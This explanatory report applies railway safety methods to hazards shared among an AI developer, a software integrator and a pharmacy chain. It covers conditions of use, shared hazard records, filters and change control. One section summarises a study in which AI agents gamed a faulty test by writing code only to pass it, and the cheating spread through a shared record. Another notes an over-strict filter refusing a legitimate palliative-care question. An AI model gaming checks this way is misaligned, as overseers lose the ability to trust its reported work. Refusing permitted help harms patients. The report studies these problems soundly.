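| Notice of a fault, from the developer to the software firm | The developer tells only its largest customers | The notice describes the developer's own app, which works differently | It arrives weeks after the fault began |

Analysts using STPA also check whether an instruction could last too long or stop too soon. For instance, the software firm might block advice on a recalled medicine, then lift the block before the pharmacies had taken the medicine off their shelves.

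Most of these answers are everyday knowledge, so the people in the room should be those who do the work. A pharmacist, for example, will know that customers say "tight chest". In the example of medicines bought abroad, the chain and the software firm's engineer would each supply one of the facts needed to spot the danger, and the developer could say whether its model tends to guess when the database finds no match.

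The firms can then assign responsibility for that hazard. The software firm might take this on and make the assistant ask for the active ingredient printed on the packet. The chain would supply a list of foreign brands its customers mention, and the developer would provide its test results on similar names. Any limits on how the software firm may use the model would go into written conditions of use.

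The EU method has a good rule for passing a hazard to another firm. A railway company that needs a safety measure it can't carry out itself may transfer the hazard, but it can't mark the hazard as controlled until the other company has assessed the risk and everyone concerned has agreed on the solution. Under that rule, a software firm that emailed the developer about confused drug names would have to keep the problem open on its list until the developer had replied with a solution that both accepted.

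Under the EU method, the firm proposing the change runs the process and must find a solution if the other firms can't agree. For the pharmacy, the software firm would do this, which already has to keep the duty table complete. It cannot force a large developer to attend, so it may have to add its own safeguard or leave out a risky feature. A developer with thousands of customers could do one analysis for each common type of product, such as health advice, and answer written questions about other products.

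The results depend heavily on who takes part. Track and train engineers meeting in 1994 might not have predicted rolling contact fatigue unless they had invited one of British Rail's researchers. But they could have asked, without knowing any metallurgy, who would slow the trains if a cracked rail could not be replaced on time. The method doesn't show how likely each hazard is, so firms still need tests and incident records to decide which to deal with first.

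Legal risk can also stop firms from working together. In 2001 the rail industry set up a joint body to study the contact between wheel and rail, and it produced much of the research described in Ingenia. Railway Gazette reported that its members later voted to close it because, with criminal charges over Hatfield pending, personal liability insurance had become impossibly expensive. Phillips's *Remembering Hatfield* says a standing committee on track and trains now sponsors similar research. AI firms planning joint analysis would do well to ask their lawyers and insurers about legal risk before the first meeting.

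### Adding tools to a model

A developer's test results describe the model in the setting where the developer tested it. Connecting the model to a search engine or a database produces a different system, even if the weights stay the same.

Voting information is a clear example, because dates and candidates change after a model's training ends. In an update on its election safeguards, Anthropic reported that two of its models searched the web on 92 and 95 per cent of test questions about the US midterms. These figures don't measure accuracy, but they do show how much the developer was relying on web search to keep the answers current. An integrator that used the same models without search would need another way to keep them current. Even with search, the models would have answered 5 to 8 per cent of the questions on their own.

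The pharmacy has the same problem with drug warnings. If the developer tested medical questions with web search on and the software firm switches search off to keep customers away from unreliable websites, the developer's results no longer apply to the assistant. Switching search off may still be sensible, but the software firm has to test the assistant again with only the drug database connected.

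### Safeguards that exist only in the developer's app

An integrator that tries a developer's own chat app may assume that the API has the same protections. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report, describes a test of seven chatbots before the US midterms. In October, 14 per cent of the chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, as were one in three of the answers from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the API.

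The nonprofit behind the test, Innovating for the Public Good, said it got comparable results on the web version. If so, missing safeguards probably do not explain most of the errors. Anthropic's reply still matters to integrators because it means a safeguard in Claude's own app may not be active when another company's product calls the model.

OpenAI has added a similar protection to its own app, ChatGPT. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a link that brings voting information, compiled with state and local election officials, into the app. An integrator building a voting guide on an OpenAI model should not assume that its product has this link unless OpenAI confirms it.

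A developer may also never find out what people ask its model through other companies' products. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives the share of American conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer app, that are about elections. People using a pharmacy's assistant or a council's website may ask quite different things.

For each protection the software firm sees in the app, it should ask the developer where that protection comes from. It may come from the model's training, in which case the firm's own assistant inherits it. It may also come from the app's instructions, which the firm could imitate, or from a separate filter, which the developer might have to switch on. If the app shows a helpline number when someone asks about an overdose, the firm needs to check that its own assistant does too, preferably by asking it the same question.

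### Cheating that spreads among agents

Many AI products now use several agents that share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether bad behaviour spreads between such agents. Vaid conducted 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six commercial models, plus some runs on open models. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. An agent could fail the test honestly, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code designed only to pass it, which Vaid counted as cheating.

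When agents on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not receive the sentence.

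Cheating then spread through the record. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record went on to cheat.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. A warning had much less effect once the record showed an accepted cheat, with 82 per cent of agents still cheating.

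Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the percentages don't carry over to medical advice. The difficulty of testing one part of a system alone does carry over. The developer supplies the model, while the integrator may write the sentence about acceptance and design the shared record. A developer that tested the model alone would have found a cheating rate of 7 per cent, and could not have predicted the rate in a team without knowing choices the integrator had yet to make.

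Suppose the software firm adds to the medicines assistant a second agent that checks whether every answer cites a leaflet. If the check accepts any leaflet, the first agent may start citing irrelevant ones, and other agents that read its accepted answers may copy it. The firms' drawing should therefore include shared records and automatic checks as signals that could be wrong. It should also show who can remove a bad example from the record, since agents may still copy a rejected example that stays there.

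### When two filters are no better than one

The developer and the software firm may each filter harmful requests, such as attempts to get opioids without a prescription. How much safety the second filter adds depends on whether it misses the same requests as the first.

Suppose that people send 10,000 harmful requests and each filter stops 90 per cent. The first filter misses 1,000. The number that get past both is

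10,000 × (share the first filter misses) × (share of those that the second also misses)

| How the filters relate | Share of the first filter's misses that the second also misses | Requests that get through |
|---|---|---|
| They fail independently | 10% | 100 |
| They share some blind spots | 40% | 400 |
| They share all their blind spots | 100% | 1,000 |
| Each firm leaves filtering to the other | No filter is running | 10,000 |

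In the first three rows, each firm can truthfully report that its filter stops 90 per cent of harmful requests, but ten times as many get through in the third row as in the first. The two reports together can't show which row describes the assistant.

Filters are likely to share blind spots if their makers trained them on similar examples, built them on the same model or tested them only in English. The track inspections at Hatfield had this weakness. Three layers of staff inspected the same rail at different intervals, but all relied mainly on sight, and more frequent inspections would not have revealed a crack that people could not see from the side of the line. Ultrasonic testing did not rely on sight, so it could have made up for this weakness if someone had understood the results.

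To measure the overlap, the firms can send the same harmful requests to both filters and count how many pass both. They need a large set because the first filter would miss only about 20 of 200 requests, and whether the second then missed two or five of those could easily be luck. The software firm is the natural choice to run this test, but it needs the developer to permit the test requests and confirm which filters are active on the API.

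A second filter can also block more ordinary questions. If each filter wrongly blocks 2 per cent of them, the two together will block between 2 and 4 per cent, including some about safe doses. Where the filters overlap almost completely, the firms may do better to replace one with a different kind of safeguard, such as having a pharmacist review certain requests.

To find the case in the fourth row, someone has to send harmful requests through the finished assistant, as a customer would, and check its responses. Comparing the firms' filters won't reveal it, because each firm may have a good filter that it has left switched off.

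## Passing on limits, test results and conditions of use

Once the firms have agreed who will deal with each hazard, each supplier has to tell its customers what its safety claims depend on. A signalling computer might be safe only within a certain temperature range, or only if someone tests its backup power every six months. The maker can't control the temperature or run the tests after the sale. A condition of use is a requirement that the supplier passes on because its safety claims hold only if the user meets it. Rail engineers call theirs safety-related application conditions.

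### How railway suppliers write conditions

The main European rules are in *EN 50129:2018* (2018), a standard for electronic signalling from CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards. It requires a supplier to link every condition of use to at least one hazard. If nobody can say what danger follows from breaking a condition, either it isn't a real condition or the supplier's hazard analysis has a gap.

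The supplier also has to name who receives each condition, such as the installer, operator or maintainer. The condition must make sense without other documents, be worded so an auditor can check it, and not refer to anything the receiver can't obtain. The standard recommends putting all the conditions in one separate document, keeping them to a minimum, and giving examples of how to comply.

A firm that receives a condition must either close it, by showing evidence that it has met it, or pass all or part of it to the next user. A firm in the middle of the chain therefore can't simply drop a condition. Our software firm, for example, could not reduce forty pages of the developer's test results to a reassuring line in a brochure, because it would have to account for each condition in them.

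CENELEC also lists common faults with these conditions. Suppliers present ordinary product information as conditions, or write conditions that better design would have made unnecessary. Some conditions are impossible to apply, and users sometimes record a condition as met when nobody has done the work. The list suggests that railways often write or apply conditions badly, so the standard is better evidence of what a good condition looks like than of how well the industry writes them.

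A new edition, CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), appeared in May 2026. It keeps the clause on managing conditions and the template for writing them. National bodies have until May 2029 to withdraw standards that conflict with it.

### What a shared hazard record shows

A list of conditions does not show whether anyone accepted them. Under the common safety method that the European Union (2013) adopted for railways, the firm proposing a change keeps a hazard record that shows which transferred hazards the other firms have not yet agreed to take on. The record also lists each hazard, its source, the safety measures, the assumptions behind them and the firm responsible for controlling it.

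Several firms may keep their own records, but guidance from Britain's rail regulator, ORR, makes the proposer responsible for coordinating an overall record. If the proposer transfers a safety requirement to another organisation, the record should show the transfer, and the contract may need to reflect it. Once the change is complete, the railway company that runs the system takes over the record and should update it if someone discovers a new hazard, new accident data arrive or an assumption changes.

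British readers should check which version of the method is in force, because RSSB's *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* is due for review towards the end of 2026, after the release of an updated regulation.

### Southall: a warning with no safe fallback

On 19 September 1997, an express from Swansea to London passed a red signal at Southall and hit a freight train crossing its path. Seven people died. The express's Automatic Warning System (AWS) was not working. AWS alerts the driver on the approach to a signal and applies the brakes if he does not respond to a warning. Sources told The Independent just after the crash that the log book already recorded the system as "isolated", or disconnected, when the driver took over at Cardiff.

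British Rail had ruled in 1978 that trains fitted with AWS must not enter service with the system isolated. But if it failed on the way, the normal procedure was to continue to the destination and take the train out of service there, according to The Independent. The signaller appears to have had no duty to treat such a train differently. He relied on a red signal to hold the express while the freight train crossed, as he would have with any other train.

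At the official inquiry, the operator, Great Western Trains, accepted that it was at fault for not turning the train at Swansea, which would have put the other cab in front. It also accepted that it should have assessed the risk of letting trains continue without AWS, the BBC reported. The driver's barrister said nobody had warned the driver about running a train in that condition or trained him to do it. The barrister also cited experts who thought a working AWS would most probably have prevented the crash, The Independent reported. He was defending a man who had passed a red signal, but the operator's admissions support much of what he said.

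In this case the driver did receive the information, but he had no instruction that made the journey safer once the system had failed, such as to reduce speed or have a second person in the cab. The existing fallback protected the timetable. An AI pharmacy assistant could have the same weakness if its drug-interaction database went down and it kept answering from the model's memory, while the error was recorded in a log that nobody had to act on.

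### Carmont: a drain that did not match its design

On 12 August 2020, a passenger train at Carmont in Scotland hit debris washed from a drain, according to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch, or RAIB (2022). The accident killed three people and injured the other six on board. The engineering firm Arup had designed the drain, and the contractor Carillion had built it for Network Rail.

Get It Right Initiative's *The causes of error that led to the Carmont derailment* explains that Carillion built the section of the drain inside the railway boundary in May 2011. A largely different team built the rest in autumn 2012, because a legal agreement with the landowner was not in place in time for the first phase. The builders added a bund, or low bank, that was not in the design and left out some connecting pipes. Rain as heavy as on the morning of the derailment was likely there only once in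 100 years, but the drain could have carried the water safely if Carillion had followed the design.

Several steps that might have revealed the difference were missing:

- RAIB found no evidence that anyone had referred the changes to Arup, RailStaff reports.
- Network Rail's project team probably did not know about the changes, and its procedures did not require it to check.
- Network Rail's audits at the time were unlikely to detect design changes that bypassed the proper process, according to Transport Network's *Drainage change led to Carmont derailment*.
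- Investigators found no drawings of the drain as built, and no evidence that anyone had prepared the health and safety file that should have contained them.

The Carmont drain then went seven years without an inspection, according to RailStaff. Other projects had similar lapses. RAIB sampled 64 projects and found no health and safety file for more than half of them, Railway Gazette reports. Five of 11 sampled drainage projects had never been entered in the system that Network Rail used to manage its assets.

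Arup's design was sound, but the drain was not built to match it. A developer's test report can be just as misleading about the finished assistant. The pharmacy chain needs a record of the assistant as built, listing the model version, instructions, tools and active filters. Someone at the chain should check this record against the running product. The chain needs a new record whenever any of the listed items is updated.

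### What EU law makes developers tell integrators

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to prepare information for integrators and keep it up to date, whether or not their products are high-risk. The information must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and help them meet their own legal duties. Annex XII sets out the minimum, which includes:

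- the tasks the model is for, and the kinds of system that integrators can build it into;
- the acceptable use policy, the licence and the release date;
- the model's architecture and number of parameters;
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and how the model works with outside software;
- the instructions and tools needed to integrate it;
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected it.

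Annex XII does not list test results. The developer must record those in a separate file, which the AI Office and national authorities can ask to see. The software firm could therefore learn how many parameters the model has without learning how often it confuses two drugs. It could reasonably argue that nobody can have a good understanding of a model's limitations without that figure, but the Act does not specify how much detail is enough.

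The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models helps a little, because developers that sign it agree to answer integrators' requests for further information needed for these purposes, normally within 14 days. The software firm should send specific questions, because the developer will probably answer a request for "all safety information" with a link to a website.

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. If the product is high-risk, the written agreement under Article 25 may provide some of the missing information.

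### Model cards, system cards and usage policies

Most large developers also publish documents that go further than Annex XII in some respects. A model card summarises what a model is for, how the developer tested it and where it performs badly. A system card usually also covers the safeguards around the model, and may report testers' attempts to get past them. Companies use the two names loosely. Barrett and colleagues recommend using both kinds of card to tell integrators about circumstances that could lead to harm.

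These cards are the most likely place to find numerical test results, but they rarely state what the software firm must do to get the same results in its own product. A card might report that the model answered 96 per cent of medical questions correctly, but not whether the developer had web search on or how long the conversations were.

A usage policy lists what customers may not do, but it is often too vague for them to check whether they comply. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI's policy barred tailored medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". A pharmacist who reads one conversation in a hundred is involved, but the pharmacy chain cannot tell from the policy whether that involvement is appropriate. It would need to ask the developer and keep the answer in the hazard record.

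### What two indexes found

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) score developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. They contacted 23 companies and assessed 13, which averaged about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36.

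The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the researchers changed the questions, added companies and gathered the information themselves for six firms, most of which had not submitted a report. Some of the decline is probably real, because several companies stopped disclosing some information. Scores fell by 2 points at Amazon, 14 at OpenAI and 37 at Mistral.

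The individual answers matter more to an integrator than the total. A developer can earn points for disclosing its water use or the cost of training, but those disclosures don't help the pharmacy's customers. It is more useful to know whether the developer publishes a log of changes, explains the protections available to outside firms and reports how well its safeguards work.

Companies generally published tests of capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for others to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model might therefore score highly on a medical exam partly because it had seen the answers, and the software firm cannot tell from the published result. The firm has a strong reason to write new questions for its own tests.

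Wan and colleagues found that the three highest scorers on the index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may ask for more information. The index covers public information, so an integrator could learn more through a good contract than the scores suggest. It also measures what companies disclose, not whether their models are safe.

The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, covers 30 prominent AI agents. These are finished products, most of them built on models from a few developers. For 25 of the 30, the researchers found no published results from the company's own safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about outside testing. Companies had published safety tests of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the most autonomy.

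That last figure is the most relevant to a deployer, because a pharmacy chain buying an agent might find a long system card for the underlying model and nothing about the agent itself. Both indexes describe 2025, and new disclosure laws have started to apply since, so a buyer should look for current documents before relying on any company's score.

### FoloToy: who noticed the breach

In November 2025, the American consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund reported on a talking teddy bear called Kumma. Its maker, FoloToy, built it on an OpenAI model, so FoloToy was both the integrator and the firm that released the product to the public. PIRG's testers found that the bear would explain where to find knives and how to light matches, and would discuss sexual topics in detail. Its safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer.

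OpenAI then suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, which forbid using its services to endanger or sexualise children. FoloToy withdrew the bear and put it back on sale later that month, after what the company described as a week of review and testing. The press soon reported that the bear was running on OpenAI's models again.

The condition was clear and the penalty was quick, yet the public learned of the breach from an outside group that had bought the toy. Each of the others could see only part of it:

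- OpenAI could process the text of the requests, but a question about matches reads much the same from a child as from an adult. It would have needed to know that the product was a toy.
- FoloToy knew who the toy was for and had written its instructions. It was the best placed to test hour-long conversations before launch.
- Parents could have noticed, but only if they were in the room for the whole conversation.

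OpenAI says it monitors customers' compliance with its rules. We can't judge from this case how well that monitoring works in general, because breaches that a developer catches early seldom make the news. But the case does show that a usage policy is a weak safeguard when customers don't have to prove compliance before launch. OpenAI could have asked any customer building products for children to submit test results from long conversations, which is the kind of evidence a railway condition requires.

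Suspension can also harm users who have done nothing wrong. If the developer suspended our software firm over some other product, the medicines assistant might stop working in every branch at once. The chain's fallback therefore has to cover losing access to the model as well as getting bad answers from it. With an open-weight model, the developer could not cut off the firm's access.

### Rewriting "may make mistakes"

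Suppose the developer's documents, and later the pharmacy's app, include a warning that the assistant "may make mistakes". The warning is true, but nobody can act on it. The developer's tests revealed a more specific problem, that the model sometimes confuses similar drug names late in long conversations. The table turns that finding into a condition of use, with the fields from the railway template plus a threshold and a fallback.

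| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | MED-07: Confirm the medicine before advising |
| Origin | Developer's tests of long conversations |
| Hazard | The assistant looks up the wrong drug and reports no interaction |
| Owner | The software firm's head of clinical safety |
| Condition | Before giving advice on interactions, the assistant shows the active ingredient it has found and asks the customer to check it against the packet |
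| Threshold | No advice about the wrong drug in 3,000 test conversations, half of them longer than 20 messages |
| Evidence | A test log giving the model version, instructions and database used, with a sample checked by one of the chain's pharmacists |
| Fallback | If a test fails, the database is unavailable or a pharmacist confirms one wrong-drug answer, the assistant stops advising on interactions and transfers customers to a pharmacist |

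The number of tests comes from a short calculation. If the assistant really gave advice about the wrong drug in 1 conversation out of 1,000, the chance of seeing no errors in 3,000 independent tests would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So a clean result is good evidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. A clean result from only 300 tests would support a rate below 1 in 100, which is poor protection for people taking several medicines. Software can run and mark most of these tests, because it only has to compare the drug in the script with the drug the assistant looked up. The result holds only for conversations like those in the test, so the scripts need to include misspellings, foreign brands and customers who change the subject.

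The software firm can't carry out the whole fallback by itself, because it employs no pharmacists. It therefore passes that part to the chain as a new condition. A shared hazard record would show where each one stands:

| Condition | From | To | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the medicine before advising | Developer | Software firm | Accepted 3 March, closed 20 March with test log |
| A pharmacist answers transferred customers within ten minutes | Software firm | Pharmacy chain | Accepted for opening hours only, still open for nights |
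| Keep the developer's overdose filter switched on | Developer | Software firm | No reply yet, still open |

The second row is the most useful because it shows, before launch, a problem that a form with a single box marked "accepted" would not have shown. The chain has no pharmacist on duty at night, so the firms must either pay for one or switch off interaction advice when the branches close.

### Would this expose trade secrets?

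Developers have a legitimate interest in keeping their methods private, and Article 53 protects trade secrets and confidential business information. A developer's test results could help a rival, and details of how people get past a filter could help others do the same.

Most conditions need much less than that. The software firm has to know that the model confuses drug names after about 20 messages, and how often, but it does not need the training data or the reason for the fault. Where the details are dangerous, the developer can give integrators the practical limit under a confidentiality agreement and show the rest to an auditor. Barrett and colleagues similarly suggest that developers can leave security vulnerabilities out of public documents and share them with auditors or other suitable parties.

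A developer has a weaker case for withholding a result that is merely embarrassing. If an integrator needs the result to decide whether to use the model for a particular purpose, or to check that its own safeguard works, the developer should either disclose it or tell customers not to use the model for that purpose.

Some developers will still refuse, and a CENELEC rule helps in that case. It covers bought-in equipment that is too complex for the buyer to model fully and that the maker did not develop to the railway standard. For each dangerous failure, the buyer must show that the failure cannot credibly happen, prove the equipment safe to the full standard, or detect the failure from outside and force the system into a safe state. With a foundation model, usually only the third option is realistic. The software firm would assume that the model might confuse any two drugs and build the confirmation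 step anyway, even though it would bother some customers unnecessarily.

### Do conditions just shift the blame?

A developer could write that "the customer must verify all outputs" and then cite that line after every accident, even though no pharmacy could meet the condition without making the assistant pointless. CENELEC notes that the more general a product is, the more conditions it tends to need, so developers of foundation models have many opportunities to write conditions like this.

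Under the European Union method in railway law, a proposer may give another firm only requirements within that firm's responsibility and control, and that firm must agree to them. The supplier still has a role after passing on a condition. If someone later finds that a safety measure is inadequate, they must tell the proposer, who informs the firm that carries out the measure. That firm must then warn everyone else it knows to be affected.

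The pharmacy firms can apply the same limit by asking whether the receiver could meet each condition on an ordinary working day, and whether the sender could more easily have removed the need for it. A receiver could not meet "Verify all outputs" on an ordinary working day. If many integrators needed the confirmation step, it might have been easier for the sender to remove the need for it.

Enforcement is difficult because a small software firm facing a large developer's standard terms may have nobody to appeal to, whereas on a railway an independent assessor examines how the proposer applied the method. The firm can still record that it did not accept the condition, and why. If the developer won't change the wording, the firm should leave out the feature that depends on the condition, because signing would only record a check that nobody will make.

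## Managing changes to models and products

Test results and conditions of use describe a system as it was when tested, and even a computer restart can make them wrong. In October 2017, an overnight restart on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales erased the line's temporary speed limits, while a screen in the control room still showed them.

### The lost speed limits on the Cambrian Coast line

On the Cambrian lines, a screen in the cab shows drivers how far they may go and how fast, replacing signals beside the track. A computer at Machynlleth, called the radio block centre, sends this information to each train by radio. Signallers enter temporary speed restrictions on a separate system called GEST, which passes them to the radio block centre. In 2017 there were seven restrictions, all near level crossings, where slower trains gave people more time to cross.

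RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) describes the failure. Just after 11 pm on 19 October, the radio block centre detected a conflict over a train's permission to move and restarted itself, as designed. This erased the temporary restrictions, which the computer kept in memory that a restart clears. GEST should then have resent them, but it sent nothing because part of its program had stopped, probably due to a corrupted database record.

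Before letting trains run, signallers had to compare the restrictions on GEST's screen with a printed list. This check could not have revealed the problem, because the part of the program that had stopped also updated the screen. The screen still showed the information from before the restart, with a green flag for every restriction, and the button for resuming service was available.

The next morning, three trains ran over the line without their drivers reporting anything. The fourth passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h, and its driver reported a fault with his display. There was no accident.

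### What the supplier and Network Rail had not established

The supplier, Ansaldo STS, knew that GEST alone did not meet the safety level the railway needed, and relied on the signallers' check to make up the shortfall. The check could work only if the screen got its information by a different route from the one that restored the restrictions. Neither the system requirements nor the software requirements included this separation. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements and a team in Spain wrote the program, probably without knowing that the two routes had to be separate. The tests did not cover a failure of the part the two routes shared.

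Ansaldo's safety argument also relied on a version of GEST that was still in development for a French high-speed line. The supplier later changed the French radio block centre so that restrictions survived a restart. It did this for convenience, so that track staff in another building would not have to check the restrictions each time. The change also happened to remove the weakness, but Ansaldo thought the Cambrian line did not need it because the signallers there could check the screen.

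The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, asked for proof that someone had independently assessed the French version, and ranked this request among its most serious comments. Ansaldo sent a review by the French railway, SNCF, that predated the change, and the assessor closed the question. Network Rail also reviewed the documents, but did not notice the missing requirement or know that the French design had changed. RAIB concluded that Network Rail probably lacked the experience and support to examine the documents rigorously enough.

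Ansaldo had not established that the check was independent, and Network Rail had not established that the evidence described the system it was buying. A software firm that relies on a developer's test report for an earlier version of a model is in much the same position as Network Rail.

After the incident, staff at Machynlleth had to follow each restart by re-entering every restriction by hand and running a test train to confirm that drivers could see them. They later replaced these steps with a second restart and a check using a separate data logger. According to Stewart (2024) in *RAIB Report*, the rail regulator did not close the recommendation for a permanent technical fix until March 2024.

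The pharmacy assistant could have a similar fault. After an update, the software firm's dashboard might show that the overdose filter is on because someone saved that setting, even if the filter isn't running. Asking the finished assistant about an overdose would check whether the filter works, much as running a test train checks a railway.

### Changes that each firm can make

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) groups the changes that can affect an AI system's risks into four layers. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies. The examples below apply his layers to the pharmacy.

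| Layer | Changes by the developer | Changes by the software firm or the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Releases a new version or withdraws an old one | Fine-tunes the model or switches to another |
| System | Alters how the model calls outside tools | Adds a tool, replaces the drug database or edits the instructions |
| Safeguards | Loosens or tightens a filter | Changes which questions go to a pharmacist |
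| Organisation and use | Keeps logs for a shorter time | Opens the assistant to new users, gives it a new purpose or cuts pharmacists' hours |

Many of these changes do not look technical. The chain can offer the assistant to care homes without an engineer editing anything, but the typical user may then be a care worker asking about a resident who takes twelve medicines. The software firm's tests may not include any conversations like that.

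A stricter safeguard can also cause harm. If the developer's new filter blocks questions about large doses of opioids, the assistant may refuse to help a palliative-care patient whose prescription is correct. The developer should therefore announce when it tightens safeguards as well as when it loosens them.

### A procedure for making a change

1. **Classify it.** The firm making the change lists the hazards and conditions of use that it could affect. If the firm can't rule out an effect on one of them, it treats the change as significant, however small the edit.
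2. **Give notice.** It tells the other firms what will change, when, and which earlier test results may no longer hold.
3. **Retest.** The software firm tests the complete assistant, concentrating on the listed hazards.
4. **Approve.** A named person at the firm accountable for each affected task accepts the results or rejects the change.
5. **Release in stages.** The new version goes to a few branches first.
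6. **Keep a way back.** The old version stays ready until the new one has run for an agreed period.

The firm making a change has to notify the others, because they may not know there is anything to ask about. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, recommends that suppliers send information about updates without waiting for a request, and answer questions that arise from a customer's own product. This requires the developer to keep a working contact at every affected integrator, because a blog announcement is easy to miss.

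Customers should get at least as much notice as they need to retest. If the software firm needs three weeks for testing and the chain's pharmacists need another week to review the results, they would have to skip some of that work with only two weeks' notice. A developer fixing a security hole may have to act at once. It should then tell its customers immediately, so the software firm can run a short set of critical tests the same day and the full set afterwards.

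Some changes will arrive without notice. The software firm can watch for them by sending the assistant the same fifty questions every morning and looking for unusual differences in the answers. Similarly, maintenance staff on the Cambrian lines now check daily that the system is sending the restrictions to trains.

A staged release finds common faults much more reliably than rare ones. Suppose the first branches handle 500 conversations and the new version gives dangerous advice in 1 out of 1,000. The chance of seeing even one failure is

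1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

A first week without reported problems is weak evidence about rare failures, so a staged release can't replace retesting. It does mean that a fault the tests missed will reach fewer people.

A rollback must restore the whole assistant, because new instructions may not suit the old model. Rehearsing the rollback is also worthwhile. On the Cambrian line, technicians tried several resets before asking the supplier for help, and normal service resumed nearly six hours after the driver passed through the restriction. Trains kept running in the meantime because signallers and drivers could use a slower procedure based on spoken and written instructions. The pharmacy's equivalent is to send customers to a pharmacist.

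When a developer withdraws a model, the software firm cannot return to the old version. It must finish testing a replacement before the withdrawal date or switch off the features it has not tested.

### When a change triggers new duties in EU law

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or alters the purpose the system was assessed for. EU product guidance allows firms to reuse tests of parts that the change did not affect. If a different firm makes the modification, Article 25 makes that firm the provider.

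Schnurr illustrates the uncertain boundary of substantial modification with a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants. If the retailer also uses it to assess employees for promotion, and adds analysis of video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. If it only adjusts the scoring weights through the vendor's settings page, it is unclear whether that counts, although the change could affect who gets an interview. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, much depends on whether the original assessment covered such a change.

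That gives providers a reason to plan for changes. In its first assessment, the software firm could state that it expects to replace the model, and specify the tests each new model must pass and the limits it must stay within. Saying only that "the model may change" would give an assessor nothing to examine. It is not settled whether regulators will accept a replacement model based on such a plan.

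Even a planned change can cause problems in another company's product. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery and a second to monitor them for deterioration afterwards. The second system's alarm thresholds depend on the first system's scores. If the first vendor recalibrates those scores in an update that its plan covers, the second system may miss patients it would have caught before, even though it hasn't changed. The update may be legally routine, but the second vendor still needs to know about it.

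A product can also take on a new purpose without anyone deciding that it should, as with the office assistant that ends up ranking job applicants. At a pharmacy chain, branch staff might start asking the medicines assistant which callers need an ambulance. The chain should check the transcripts for such new uses, because nobody is likely to submit them to a change procedure.

Small updates can also add up. If ten updates each add one wrong answer per 1,000, together they add ten per 1,000, but comparing each update only with the previous version might miss every increase. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reviews of whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, though he notes the extra burden on firms. His series of papers had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would bear some of that burden. With less effort,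 the software firm could compare each new release with both the previous one and the one it originally assessed.

The Act does little to make firms tell one another about changes. According to Schnurr, a firm that modifies a system appears to have no direct duty under the Act to notify the original provider. The three pharmacy firms would have to agree among themselves to give notice of changes.

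### Does computing power measure the risk?

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that, under a separate rule, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a model provider if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. The firm then has to document only its changes and new training data. The guidelines behind this rule are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

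According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Computing power is a rule of thumb for judging this. When the modifier doesn't know how much the original training used, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives substitute thresholds of one-third of 10²³ operations, or one-third of 10²⁵ if the model poses systemic risk. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises firms to keep a running total, because several small modifications might together exceed the threshold.

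Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near it. Suppose a developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model with 100 billion parameters, so the threshold is 10²⁵. The software firm fine-tunes it on 10,000 conversations of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) each. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total is

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸

That is more than a million times below the threshold. Yet researchers have repeatedly found that fine-tuning on a few examples can weaken a model's refusals, sometimes even when the examples are harmless. So the firm could damage the safeguards its customers rely on without becoming a model provider.

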